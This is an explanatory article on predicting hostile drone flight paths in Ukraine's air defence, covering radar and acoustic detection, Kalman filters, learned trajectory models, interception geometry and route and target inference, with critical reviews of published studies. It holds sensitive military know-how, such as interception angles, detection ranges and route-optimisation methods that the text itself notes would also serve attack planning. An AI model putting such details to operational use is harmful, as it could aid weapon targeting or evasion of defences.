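# Predicting the flight routes of hostile drones with machine learning: military uses and human control

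## How air defence against drones works and where prediction enters

Air defence means finding, tracking and destroying hostile aircraft and missiles before they reach their targets. Since 2022 Russia has sent long-range drones against Ukrainian cities, power plants and railways, and Ukraine has had to build a defence against them while under attack. Part of that defence is software that estimates where a drone will be in a few seconds, where it is heading over the next half hour, or where the next attacks will come. Some of this software applies equations of motion or written rules, and some uses machine learning, which means that developers fit it to records of past events. How useful an estimate is, and how much it leaves for a person to decide, depends on which step of the defence uses it.

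### One-way attack drones

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to a target and destroys itself on impact. Russia's standard type is the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which has a piston engine and a propeller. Before launch, the crew loads a list of waypoints, points on the map that the drone passes in order. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian planners often routed the drones low along riverbeds such as the Dnipro's, where early-warning radar could not detect them. Russia later added an antenna that filters out jamming of satellite navigation signals, and debris from 2024 contained mobile-phone modems and Starlink equipment.

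Some versions also carry a live link to an operator, who can change the route after the defenders have predicted it. *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026) includes a photograph of a Geran-3 that Ukraine recovered intact in September 2025 with a camera and link equipment on board. Pahulych, in *Ruski dronovi na mlazni pogon*, reports that Russian forces now use remote control on their faster drones.

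The Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5 have jet engines and fly several times faster than the propeller type. The newest, the Geran-5, has a top speed of 600 km/h, or 10 km a minute, according to UNITED24 Media's *Geran-5*. A propeller drone flying at an illustrative 180 km/h covers 3 km a minute.

The low price of these drones is a large part of the threat. Black (2025), in *Russian Drone Warfare*, puts the price of an imported Shahed at about $200,000 and that of a Russian-made Geran-2 at $35,000. The missiles that Ukraine fired at them in 2022 cost from just over $1 million to about $1.3 million each. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that a drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, and put the ratio of missile cost to drone cost at roughly 26 to 1. That ratio assumes a $1.3 million missile and a $50,000 drone; for a $20,000 drone it would be 65 to 1. Such ratios leave out the value of what the drone would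 have hit, and a defender who saves a power station with a million-dollar missile may well save more than the missile cost. The supply of missiles limits defenders more than the price does. Russia launches drones in waves, so that more arrive at once than a battery can engage, and mixes in Gerberas, foam-bodied decoys that cost about $10,000 and resemble a Geran-2 on radar. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Dutch F-35 fighters fired missiles costing nearly $2 million each at Gerberas.

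### How many fly and how many get through

Most figures on the attacks come from Ukrainian officials, who count both the drones launched and those shot down, and outsiders can do little to check either number. The defence ministry put the past winter's total at around 27,000 Shahed-type drones, according to LB.ua's *Ukraine and Palantir develop AI-powered system for detailed analysis*. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones in a single week of May 2026. Launches then fell, while Ukraine's interceptor drones were shooting down large numbers. Jet-powered drones also arrived, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

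President Volodymyr Zelensky reported 2,730 jet-powered drones for September, of which Ukraine stopped about 55%. For October, the Armed Forces of Ukraine reported 6,473 launches of all Shahed types and 4,859 kills (75%) in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. The rate was 66% for jet drones and 89% for propeller drones. By late November, the weekly rates were 77% and 91%, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. That week, 255 jet drones and roughly 70 other drones were not shot down. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, claimed that Ukraine was shooting down at least 80% of the jet drones and 95 to 100% of the rest, depending on the weather. Fenbert (2026) reports both his figures and Zelensky's in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi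 says*.

These percentages depend on what is counted. For October, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026), in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, listed 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 slower drones, almost 2,300 more than the Armed Forces' total. The ministry included Gerberas and another decoy type, the Parodiya, so the difference roughly indicates how many cheap decoys fly with the armed drones. For the whole of November, the newsletter Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 drones launched, about 44% of them jets, and 82% downed. This tally deserves some caution because it also lists more missiles destroyed than launched.

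### The engagement chain

Destroying a drone takes five steps, together called the engagement chain: detection, tracking, identification, weapon assignment and firing.

Detection starts with radar, which sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. The waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides low aircraft. Over flat ground, the maximum detection distance in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the drone in metres. An antenna at 10 m can detect a drone flying at 50 m from about 42 km away, and one flying at 2,000 m from almost 200 km. Defenders therefore have 14 minutes' warning of the lower drone if it flies at 3 km a minute, but only four at jet speed. Flying higher gives them more warning but puts the drone out of reach of machine guns, which Black notes is why Russia has moved to higher altitudes.

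Ukraine fills the gap near the ground with microphones. Its Zvook network has thousands of listening posts on towers and utility poles, with software trained to tell a Shahed's engine from other noise. The microphones send out no signal that would give away their position. Thermal and ordinary cameras show drones at short range, and soldiers still watch the sky by eye.

Tracking combines these scattered reports into one record per object, called a track, which is a series of estimates of the drone's position and speed. This is difficult on a busy night, when it may be unclear whether two microphones picked up the same aircraft or two different ones.

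Identification determines whether an object is an armed drone, a decoy, a friendly aircraft or a bird. Engine sound helps, as does micro-Doppler processing, a radar technique that picks out the small fluctuations that moving parts add to an echo. Dutch radars in Ukraine gained this capability so that they could find drones made of composite materials. A mistake in identification can waste a missile on a foam decoy or let an armed drone through.

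Weapon assignment is the decision about which crew, gun, missile or interceptor goes against which target. The choice is wide, and every option has a drawback:

- Surface-to-air missiles reach far and high, but they are scarce and Ukraine needs them against cruise and ballistic missiles.
- Anti-aircraft guns such as the German Gepard fire cheap ammunition over a short range.
- Mobile fire teams carry heavy machine guns and searchlights on vehicles. They can move to where the drones are coming, provided that someone tells them in time.
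- Jamming drowns or falsifies the satellite signals that a drone steers by. It loses force against filtering antennas and against drones that navigate by comparing camera images with the terrain.
- Interceptor drones, uncrewed aircraft that destroy other drones in flight, usually by collision, fly at more than 200 km/h and up to about 7 km high. Kostiuk and colleagues put their price near $1,000, though a press article that they cite has $2,500 for one model, the Sting.
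- Fighter aircraft can catch jets. Drapatyi credits F-16s with 40% of all the jet-powered drones shot down, and also admits to problems with the supply of their missiles.

Jet-powered drones have upset this mix. Altman (2026) reports in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that the Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade low-cost interceptors. This pushes defenders back towards the expensive options. Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the air war is becoming a contest over reaction time.

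Firing is the last step in the chain. *Evolution of Methods for Countering Drone-Based Airborne Threats* (Volkov, Oriehov and colleagues, 2026) uses five seconds as the benchmark for the whole cycle of detecting, evaluating and responding. This figure comes from earlier literature and represents what a defence might achieve, not a measurement from the field.

### Three kinds of prediction

Defenders can use prediction at several points in this chain and before it begins. The three kinds of prediction differ in how far ahead they extend and in how defenders use them.

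| Prediction | Looks ahead | What it estimates | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track prediction | Seconds | Where an object already on the screen will be next | Where to aim or steer |
| Route prediction | Minutes to hours | The path and target of a drone in flight | Whom to alert, where to place crews |
| Attack forecast | Before any drone is in sight | Where, when and how heavily drones will come | How to plan and share out defences |

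The size of error that a defender can tolerate differs just as much. If a shell takes two seconds to arrive, a propeller drone at the assumed 180 km/h moves 100 m in that time, and a jet drone at 600 km/h moves more than 300 m. The gun therefore has to aim ahead of the drone, and an error of 20 m in the predicted position may mean a miss. A route estimate that is wrong by several kilometres can still help place a gun team on a useful hill. Route forecasts can also be wrong on any one night and still be useful if they lead to better placement of the defences over many nights.

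In a hypothetical attack by a single propeller drone, planners use an attack forecast two days before the launch to judge that strikes on the power grid in one region are likely, and they move an interceptor crew there. (A joint Ukrainian and NATO forecasting model is meant for such planning.) At 23:00 the drone crosses into defended territory 50 m above a river. A microphone picks up its engine, and four minutes later a second microphone picks it up 12 km downstream. These two reports are enough for a track with a rough course and speed.

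At this point, software predicts the drone's route. The river leads to a substation 90 km further on, half an hour's flight away, but a rail junction lies to the west. Suppose the software gives the substation a 60% probability, the junction 30% and everywhere else 10%. The duty officer alerts both places and sends a mobile fire team to a bridge on the way to the substation. At 23:15 the drone reaches a waypoint and turns west. The estimate changes, and the fire team is no longer on the drone's route. The interceptor crew can still reach the drone, so the officer assigns it the target.

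The crew launches an interceptor, and software repeatedly projects the hostile drone's track a few seconds ahead so that the pilot can steer towards where the drone will be. On some automated interceptors, a camera locks on to the drone and takes over the steering in the last moments before the two aircraft collide.

A jet-powered drone at 600 km/h would have covered the 90 km in nine minutes, and the fire team might never have left its base. An interceptor that flies at 250 km/h cannot catch such a target from behind. It has to be near the drone's path already, so the faster the drone, the more the defence depends on predicting its route early.

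Ukraine uses software for this middle stage. Kostiuk and colleagues report that in 2024 two of its air-defence networks, Virazh and Safe Skies, received algorithms that combine acoustic, thermal and radar data to predict flight paths and rank targets for the mobile teams. They give no accuracy figure for the predictions.

### What it means for a model to be learned

A model here is a procedure that turns sensor data into an estimate. The simplest model comes from physics and calculates the next position as the present position plus velocity multiplied by time. A programmer can also write rules, for example that a drone following a river will keep following it.

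A learned model's rule is fitted to data rather than written by hand. Developers choose a flexible formula f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. They collect past flights for which they know both the early part, x, and what the drone did next, y. A computer then adjusts θ to make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(f(x; θ) − y)², as small as it can. If most drones in the records followed rivers, the fitted model will reproduce that pattern, along with others that no analyst had noticed. Zvook's recognition of engine sounds uses the same principle, with recordings in place of flights.

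More than 100 companies are using Brave1 Dataroom, a Ukrainian platform for battlefield data, to train over 80 models for detecting and intercepting air targets, LB.ua reported, citing the ministry's announcement. The ministry aims to identify every air target and intercept at least 95% of them. The announcement gave no test results for any of the models.

A learned model depends on the flight records used to train it. A model trained on flights from before June 2026 would have had few jets in its data, so it could have been accurate in May and poor by August without any software fault. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee the jets, and a model trained on the same past would probably have done no better. A fair test therefore uses flights later than all the training data, because a test on flights from the same weeks tends to overstate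 the model's accuracy.

How much machine learning can add also depends on how far ahead the defender needs to predict. Over two seconds, the drone's momentum largely determines its path, so a physical equation works well without any training. Momentum is almost no help in predicting the next turn over half an hour, when the defender has to guess the plans of the people who set the waypoints.

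## Predicting where a drone will be in the next few seconds

To aim ahead of a drone, defenders must rely on sensor readings that are always slightly inaccurate and slightly out of date. The standard way to predict the drone's track is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Researchers still use it as the baseline for judging learned models.

### The Kalman filter

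A Kalman filter stores a list of numbers describing each drone's motion, called the state, and the uncertainty of those numbers. In the simplest version, the state is the drone's position p and velocity v along each axis. The uncertainty consists of a standard deviation σ for each number and the correlations between the numbers' errors. The true value lies within one σ of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

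With every new sensor reading, the filter makes a prediction and then a correction. The prediction comes from a motion model. Under the constant-velocity model, after a time step Δt,

p′ = p + v·Δt and v′ = v.

The uncertainty grows during this step because any error in the velocity becomes an error in position, and because a real drone speeds up, slows down and drifts in the wind. To allow for such changes, the designer adds extra uncertainty, called process noise, at each step.

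The correction then moves the predicted position part of the way towards the new measurement z:

p = p′ + K(z − p′), where K = σ′² / (σ′² + σz²).

Here σ′ is the uncertainty of the prediction and σz that of the sensor. Suppose the prediction puts the drone 1,000 m from the radar with σ′ = 30 m, and the radar measures 1,040 m with σz = 40 m. Then K is 900/2,500 = 0.36 and the new estimate is 1,014 m. Its uncertainty is 24 m, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way, so if the radar repeatedly detects the drone further along than predicted, the speed estimate rises.

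The software predicts future positions by repeating the prediction step without any correction. If the initial position uncertainty is 24 m, the speed uncertainty is 3 m/s and the two errors are independent, the position uncertainty after τ seconds is √(24² + (3τ)²). That is 25 m after 2 seconds, 38 m after 10 and 93 m after 30. Process noise increases these figures further.

Setting the process noise is the main difficulty. If it is too low, the filter gives new measurements too little weight and lags behind a turn. If it is too high, the estimate jumps with every bad reading. In *Event-Only Drone Trajectory Forecasting with RPM-Modulated Kalman Filtering*, S.M., Habibiroudkenar and colleagues (2026) adjusted the process noise during the flight. They used an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel within microseconds instead of taking whole pictures, so it can pick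 up the flicker of propeller blades. They raised the process noise when the propellers spun fast, because a drone at high thrust is more likely to manoeuvre. This cut the error in predictions 0.8 seconds ahead by about 5%.

No single motion model fits a drone that alternates between straight flight and turns, so multiple-model filters run several models at once and weight each by how well it matched the latest measurements. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026) combines such a filter with three different sensors and calculates the regions the drone is highly likely to reach. A region is more useful to a gunner than a single point because it also shows when the prediction is too imprecise to fire on.

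### From a predicted position to an interception point

Let r be the line from the launcher to the drone at this moment, v the drone's velocity and w the speed of the shell or interceptor. After t seconds the drone is at r + vt, and the interceptor can have reached any point at a distance of wt. The two can meet when |r + vt| = wt, and squaring both sides gives

(v² − w²)t² + 2(r·v)t + r² = 0.

The smallest positive solution is the time to interception, and r + vt is the interception point. For example, a propeller drone crosses at 50 m/s, 1 km from an interceptor that flies at 250 km/h (69 m/s). Excluding takeoff and climb, the interceptor needs 21 seconds to reach the drone and must head for a point about 1,040 m further along the drone's path.

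If the drone is faster than the interceptor, the equation may have no positive solution. It has one only if the interceptor lies within an angle of the drone's heading whose sine is w/v. For a jet drone at 600 km/h and the same interceptor, that angle is about 25 degrees. An interceptor launched by a crew 10 km from the jet drone can therefore reach it only if the crew is within about 4 km of the drone's path ahead.

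The calculation assumes that the drone will hold its course. A shell cannot adjust if that assumption fails, but an interceptor's software solves the equation again after each track update, so a poor prediction at 20 seconds may only lengthen the interceptor's route. Accuracy matters most over the last few seconds, when an onboard camera takes over the steering on some models.

### What a turn does to the prediction

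Suppose a drone flying at 50 m/s starts to turn at 3 degrees a second just after the last measurement. That is 0.0524 radians a second, so the drone follows a circle with a radius of 50/0.0524 ≈ 955 m. In 10 seconds it turns through 30 degrees and moves 955 × sin 30° ≈ 477 m forward and 955 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 128 m to the side. A straight-line prediction puts it 500 m forward, which is wrong by √(23² + 128²) ≈ 130 m.

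| Time since last measurement | Error of the straight-line prediction |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 m |
| 5 seconds | 33 m |
| 10 seconds | 130 m |
| 30 seconds | 1,100 m |

Over short times, the error is roughly ½at², where a is the sideways acceleration (here 2.6 m/s²) and t is the time. Halving the time to impact cuts the error to a quarter. A jet drone banking at the same angle (about 15 degrees) changes heading more slowly but has the same sideways acceleration, so it also ends up about 130 m from its straight-line prediction after 10 seconds.

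A filter that includes a turning model will follow a drone's turn once it has a few measurements from the turn, but it does not predict when the turn will begin or end.

Even a gentle turn can make a straight-line forecast inaccurate if it reaches far enough ahead. *Kinematic design as a means of specification of aircraft coordinates* (Fostiak, Aftanaziv and colleagues, 2025) models a Shahed-type drone that flies at 35 m/s and turns at 1.3 degrees a second. Three observers on the ground measure their distance to the drone every 10 seconds to fix its position. The researchers propose to extend the path by up to 60 seconds without machine learning, and expect metre-level accuracy. Their equation describes an arc, but the forecast positions they list continue in a straight line from the last two measured points. After 50 seconds, the listed position is more than 1.1 km from the arc.

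### What learned models add

A learned model can capture patterns that the equations of motion leave out. Fish and Bobrovsky (2020), in *Neural Network Tracking of Moving Objects with Unknown Equations of Motion*, accept that the Kalman filter gives the best results when the designer knows those equations. On some paths with unknown equations, however, their neural network's error was up to 60% lower than the filter's. Hostile drones fall between these two cases, since defenders understand the aircraft's physics fairly well but do not know the commands steering it.

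Most of the learned models belong to four families, including recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models. A recurrent network, usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads the track one point at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. A transformer takes in all the points at once and calculates how strongly each should influence the others. A state-space model also carries a memory from step to step, but updates it with a linear equation much like the Kalman filter's motion model. In Mamba, a widely used version, the coefficients of that equation change with the input.

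Diffusion models start from random numbers and refine them into a plausible path over many passes, which takes time. Running the model several times gives several possible paths, which is useful when a drone might turn either way. In *Diffusion-based 4D Trajectory Prediction and Distributed Control for UAV Swarms* (2026), a diffusion model's final error was 18% lower than the next-best method's and 48% lower than that of a Kalman filter adapted to non-linear motion, but the model was slow to run.

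Developers can also build a neural network into the filter. *KalmanNet* (2021) uses a recurrent network to calculate the gain K when the designer only partly knows the equations of motion. Nyblom, Ovrén and Gustafsson (2026), in *Residual Kalman Dynamics for Event-Based UAV Forecasting*, keep the filter's prediction and train a network to supply the acceleration that the constant-velocity model lacks. This design is attractive for safety-critical systems because the filter's ordinary prediction remains if the network's correction is close to zero.

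Researchers score all these methods by displacement error, the distance between the predicted and the true position. For predictions p̂ₖ and true positions pₖ over T time steps, the two usual measures are

average displacement error = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖

final displacement error = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖.

The final error is the relevant one for a gunner, provided that the last time step matches the shell's flight time. Published errors are usually averages over many flights, so a model can score well and still be far off on the few flights with a sharp turn. Camera studies often give the error in pixels, and converting these to metres requires knowing how far away the drone was.

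### Results on small drones

*Label-Free Long-Horizon 3D UAV Trajectory Prediction* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts a drone's position up to five seconds ahead from video. During training, laser scanners (lidar) and radar supply the drone's path automatically, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The network, a version of Mamba, processes both the images and event-camera data, which the researchers simulated from ordinary video because they had no suitable event camera. They tested it on MMAUD, a public set of recordings of four types of commercial drone flying over rooftops and car parks, within 100 m of the sensors.

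According to the abstract, the method reduces the five-second error by around 40% without manual labels. The detailed results support that figure only for a version trained on precise positions from a laser tracker. Its error was 3.85 m, 39% less than the best competing method's 6.29 m. The version trained without those positions had an error of 6.20 m, an improvement of just over 1%, and was already off by 1.95 m at time zero, before any prediction. At night the five-second error rose to 15 m, and a method that used only microphones did better, at 10.8 m. The competing methods all extended the path in a straight line, and none used a Kalman filter to predict it, so the test doesn't show whether the network predicts motion better than a good filter would.

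*Efficient UAV Trajectory prediction* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same set of recordings. Its system is a neural network that combines lidar and radar data to estimate where the drone is now, not where it will be. The system contains no diffusion model, although the paper's English title includes the words "deep diffusion framework". The position error was 1.67 m, compared with 2.79 m for a Kalman-based method that had only lidar, so the 40% improvement reflects an extra sensor as well as a different algorithm.

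A better estimate of a drone's present state helps prediction mainly if the speed is right. Gao and colleagues' network initially had a speed error of 5.26 m/s, which would add more than 50 m of error to a 10-second forecast. Removing outliers and smoothing the track reduced the speed error to 1.38 m/s, slightly better than the baseline's 1.73 m/s. Part of this clean-up replaces a bad position with the average of the positions in the frames before and after it, so a live system would have to wait for the later frames. Those delays matter when the forecast covers only a few seconds.

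Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UAV-MM3D*, compare a Kalman filter directly with learned models. Their data are synthetic. A simulator originally built for driving research generated several hundred thousand frames showing seven commercial drone models in eight kinds of weather, mostly 20 to 60 m from the sensors. Each method received one second of track and had to predict the next one, three or five seconds. The final errors, in metres, were:

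| Method | 1 second | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 9.85 | 33.50 | 58.96 |
| LSTM | 4.97 | 17.78 | 27.84 |
| Network using track and camera image | 4.32 | 17.29 | 26.94 |

The learned models cut the filter's error roughly in half. Adding the camera image, which shows how the drone is tilted, reduced the five-second error by only another 3%.

The filter's result looks suspiciously poor, however. No drone in the simulation can fly faster than 27 m/s. If the filter had started with the right velocity, a drone could only be 10 m from its predicted position after one second by accelerating at almost 20 m/s², twice the acceleration of gravity. The error also grows roughly in proportion to time, which suggests a wrong starting velocity more than turns. Zou and colleagues do not describe how they tuned the filter. The simulated drones flew along flattened ovals, a pattern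 that a network can learn from the training flights but a general-purpose filter cannot.

Ukrainian researchers Шурипа and Мазурець (2025) tested short-term prediction from ordinary video in *Нейромережеве короткострокове прогнозування траєкторій БПЛА у відеопотоці на основі трансформерної архітектури*. Their small transformer uses the last second of a track (30 positions) to predict the next two seconds (60 positions). On Anti-UAV, a public set of drone videos, the final error was 17.4 pixels, or 1 to 2% of the picture's width. The transformer needs so little computing power that it could run on a cheap processor next to the camera.

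A longer manuscript on the same method, *Метод нейромережевого виявлення та прогнозування траєкторій БПЛА у відеопотоці*, gives a final error of 251 pixels for Kalman-type filters, 14 times as much. It does not explain how the filters were set up either, and a gap that large more likely reflects poorly tuned filters than a transformer's true advantage in a two-second forecast.

Шурипа and Мазурець acknowledge that their method predicts positions in the camera image rather than in space, requires a stationary camera, and predicts only two seconds ahead. The transformer also produces a single path with no indication of uncertainty, although they note that security applications need confidence intervals or a corridor of likely movement. Without either, a gunner cannot tell how reliable a prediction is.

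### How strong the simple filter is

Large gains over a Kalman filter should be checked carefully, because researchers tend to put far more effort into training the network than into tuning the filter. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) compared three neural models with a standard filter in radar tracking, and all three had lower errors. Once the researchers had also optimised the filter's noise settings, it beat all three in one benchmark, and only one network stayed ahead in another. *Optimization or Architecture* (2023) argues that a comparison with an untuned filter can make a network look superior even if its complicated design adds nothing.

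Networks can also do worse outside the conditions in which they were first tested. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024) found that KalmanNet, trained on real radar data from cars, was less accurate and less stable than a multiple-model filter.

The best evidence from real drones comes from FRED, a public set of seven hours of video and event-camera recordings of five small drone models. In tests by S.M. and colleagues, a plain Kalman filter had a final error of 32.8 pixels after 0.4 seconds, compared with 45.2 for the best neural network. After 0.8 seconds, the errors were 81.5 pixels for the filter and 83.9 for the network. Extending a straight line from the last four positions did almost as well as the filter. The gap between the filter and the networks narrowed quickly, so the networks may well be better at two or three seconds, but the tests did not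 extend that far.

Nyblom and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency then improved on a carefully tuned filter using the same recordings. One of their corrections, a linear formula, used only the drone's position in the picture and its velocity, not its appearance. It reduced the final error at 0.8 seconds from 94.7 to 81.9 pixels.

Some of that gain probably comes from how people made the recordings. For example, a drone near the edge of the picture may be more likely to turn back towards the middle, because the pilot wants to keep it in view. To test this, Nyblom and colleagues removed the half of the samples that contributed most to such patterns. The networks that also used event-camera data still had some advantage, so they had learned something about the drone's own movement and not just the pilots' habits.

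### From test recordings to an attack

These data sets contain small multirotor drones close to the sensors, where a camera can often see the airframe, so none of them resembles a Geran attack. A Geran flies at 50 m/s or more, and defenders may have to track it by radar or sound from many kilometres away. The tests also leave out some of the hardest parts of tracking. For example, S.M. and colleagues gave their filter the drone's correct position in each frame, so their results do not account for missed detections or confusion between two drones.

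Some of the differences make prediction easier in war. A small multirotor can stop or reverse within a second or two, whereas a winged drone flying between waypoints spends most of its time on a straight course, so the constant-velocity model works much better for the winged drone. Learned models can improve predictions more for agile quadcopters near the front line than for long-range drones.

A more serious gap is that nobody who flew or simulated these drones was trying to be unpredictable. If an attacker programs a drone to turn left or right at random, the past track contains no information about the next turn, and more training data will not change that. For a turn at 3 degrees a second, the best single guess will still be almost 130 m out after 10 seconds. A camera that shows the aircraft starting to bank can shorten the delay before the defence notices the turn. If the attacker uses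 the same weaving pattern every night, a model can learn it from earlier attacks, but this helps only until the attacker changes it.

For most firing decisions against long-range drones, a well-tuned Kalman filter is probably good enough. During a shell's two-second flight, the turn in the example moves the drone only 5 m from the predicted point, and the sensor error may well be larger. An interceptor that receives frequent track updates can correct its course in flight. In both cases, better sensors and more frequent measurements are likely to help more than a more complicated model.

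Learned models are more promising when a weapon flies for five or ten seconds without correction, when measurements are infrequent, or when the target is a quadcopter. To justify using a learned model in these cases, developers would need to show that it beats a tuned multiple-model filter on tracks from real attacks that took place after the training data was collected. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

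## Predicting a drone's route and target

A drone that has flown west for ten minutes will keep flying west only if its planners put the next waypoint there. If a propeller drone flying at 3 km a minute turns 40 degrees ten minutes from now, then half an hour from now it will be 41 km from where a straight-line forecast puts it. Filtering cannot reveal that turn in advance, so the defender has to infer what the planners want to hit and what route they chose.

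*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) treats predicting a drone's route and target as a separate step of counter-drone defence, called "designation of intent", between identifying the drone and engaging it.

A defender can infer the attacker's plan by assuming that the attacker picks a good route and computing it, or by learning from past flights which routes and targets the attacker tends to choose. The defender can also combine these methods, using computed routes to judge how well a drone's path fits each possible target and past attacks to estimate how likely each target was before considering the drone's path.

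### Computing the attacker's best route

Route-planning software represents the map as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Each edge has a weight, such as its length or the danger of flying along it, and the software searches for the path with the lowest total weight. If no weight is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, is guaranteed to find that path. A defender can run the same calculation from the attacker's side. This approach is more plausible if the attacker also plans with software. Kostenko (2026) reported in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* that Russia uses AI to plan drone routes.

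The choice of route depends on how the planners weigh distance against the risk of the drone being shot down. Suppose a direct route of 200 km carries a 30% risk, and a detour of 260 km carries 5%. If the planners would fly 2 km further to avoid each percentage point of risk, the direct route is equivalent to 260 km of risk-free flight and the detour to 270 km, so they fly direct. At 3 km per point, the totals are 290 km and 275 km, so they take the detour. The defender doesn't know how much further the planners would fly to reduce the risk, or which air-defence positions the attacker has located.

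A drone's fuel supply does little to narrow down its possible targets. Romanenko, quoted by RBC-Ukraine in 2024, estimated that a Shahed launched from Cape Chauda in Crimea reaches the Ukrainian coast in about an hour and a half and can then circle over the country for another six hours. At the speed he gives, 200 km/h, it can fly 1,200 km in those six hours, enough for a long detour to almost any target.

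### A search by simulated ants

Khudov, Kivshar and colleagues (2026), in *Method for Predicting the Flight Path of Long-Range Unmanned Aerial Systems*, apply this approach to long-range drones. They work at the Ivan Kozhedub Kharkiv National Air Force University, so their method comes from inside the Ukrainian military. They represent the airspace as a graph and give each edge a length d, an energy cost c, a risk r and a flight time t. The predicted route is the path P that minimises

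F(P) = w₁Σd + w₂Σc + w₃Σr + w₄Σt,

where the sums run over the edges of the path and the weights w₁ to w₄ set the importance of each cost.

They find this path with an ant algorithm, a search method modelled on the scent trails of ants. Each simulated ant builds a path edge by edge. At every node, it picks the next edge with a probability proportional to τᵃ × (1/L)ᵇ, where τ is the edge's "pheromone", a number that grows when good paths use the edge, L is the edge's weight, and the exponents a and b control the influence of each. After each round, all pheromone shrinks by 10%, and each ant adds Q/F(P) to the edges it used, where F(P) is the weight of its path, so paths with lower weight gain more. The "elite" version also adds e × Q/F(P\*) to the edges of the best path found so far, P\*, where e is the number of elite ants.

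The test used a map with a start in one corner and a destination in the opposite one. Every path had to pass through one turning point from a first set of 100 and then one from a second set of 100. The only goal was to minimize distance. Khudov and colleagues ran each version twice with 30 ants and compared the paths after 100 and 200 iterations. The simple version produced visibly crooked paths in both runs because it had settled early on a short first leg that led in a poor direction, and another 100 iterations did not help. The elite version was close to the straight line after 100 iterations and practically on it after 200.

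This is a very easy problem, and its answer was known beforehand, since the shortest path between two corners is a straight line. There are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible paths, and an ordinary computer can check them all in a fraction of a second and find the best one. The 30 ants build 6,000 paths in 200 iterations without guaranteeing that they find the best. The comparison also relies on pictures of the paths and gives no path lengths or computing times.

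Khudov and colleagues describe the elite ants as part of the total, yet they set e, the number of elite ants, to 100 when the total is 30. The formula uses e as a multiplier, so the best path found so far receives at least 100/130, or 77%, of all new pheromone in each round. This speeds up the search on a simple map. Where several routes are almost equally good, it could make the search settle too early, which is the fault the researchers found in the simple version of the algorithm.

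A larger problem for air defence is that the program was given the destination, which is what a defender most needs to find out. The test also left out energy, risk and time, and used no recorded flights. The method is optimisation, not machine learning, because nothing in it is fitted to past attacks. It computes the route a planner ought to choose, but the test provides no evidence about whether Russian planners choose such routes. The same calculation would be just as useful for planning an attack. Kivshar also contributed an abstract on planning routes for "Deep Strike" drones to the university's December 2025 conference on uncrewed aviation.

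### From the route back to the target

Route costs can also help when the destination is unknown. The idea comes from goal recognition, a branch of AI research that tries to infer someone's goal from their actions. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) compares the cost of reaching each goal in a way that fits the observed actions with the cost of reaching it in a way that does not. The more the first cost exceeds the second, the less probable the goal. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) explains that, in navigation, a destination is unlikely if there was a shorter way to it than the path taken.

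Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, reduced the calculation to two costs for each possible target g:

Δ(g) = c(n, g) − c(s, g),

where c is the cost of the best route between two points, s is the starting point and n is the current position. The distance already flown does not appear because it is the same for every target. The target with the lowest Δ ranks first. A common way to turn these costs into probabilities, which *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) also describes, is to make the likelihood of each target proportional to e^(−βΔ). A high β means that the observer expects the planner to keep closely to the cheapest route.

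This helps air defence because a launch area and a single radar contact are enough to rank the targets, even if the track has gaps. Software could calculate the ranking for every point on the map before an attack begins. But ignoring the earlier track also discards signs of deception. A drone that has zigzagged for an hour produces the same ranking as one that flew straight to the same spot. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, address this with a formula that lowers the confidence of the prediction when the observed path looks inefficient.

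### Learning from past flights

Records of past attacks show habits that a calculation of the shortest and safest route would miss. Texty (2023), a Ukrainian news outlet, mapped drone and missile flights from September and October and identified two main drone paths, both towards the military airfield at Starokostiantyniv. More recently, according to prm.ua, the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that jet drones attacking Kyiv often fly along the border with Belarus, possibly to navigate by Belarusian mobile-phone networks. A model trained on the flights could learn this route without data on the phone networks, while a program that minimised length and risk would find it only if someone had included them.

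The records have gaps, however. Pavlo Yelizarov, deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said in an interview covered by Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026) that drones could drop out of the statistics if they crossed a region without hitting it. The air force now tracks each drone across regions and counts how many enter and leave. Older records probably contain many routes that break off partway, which makes them poor training data for predicting where a flight will end.

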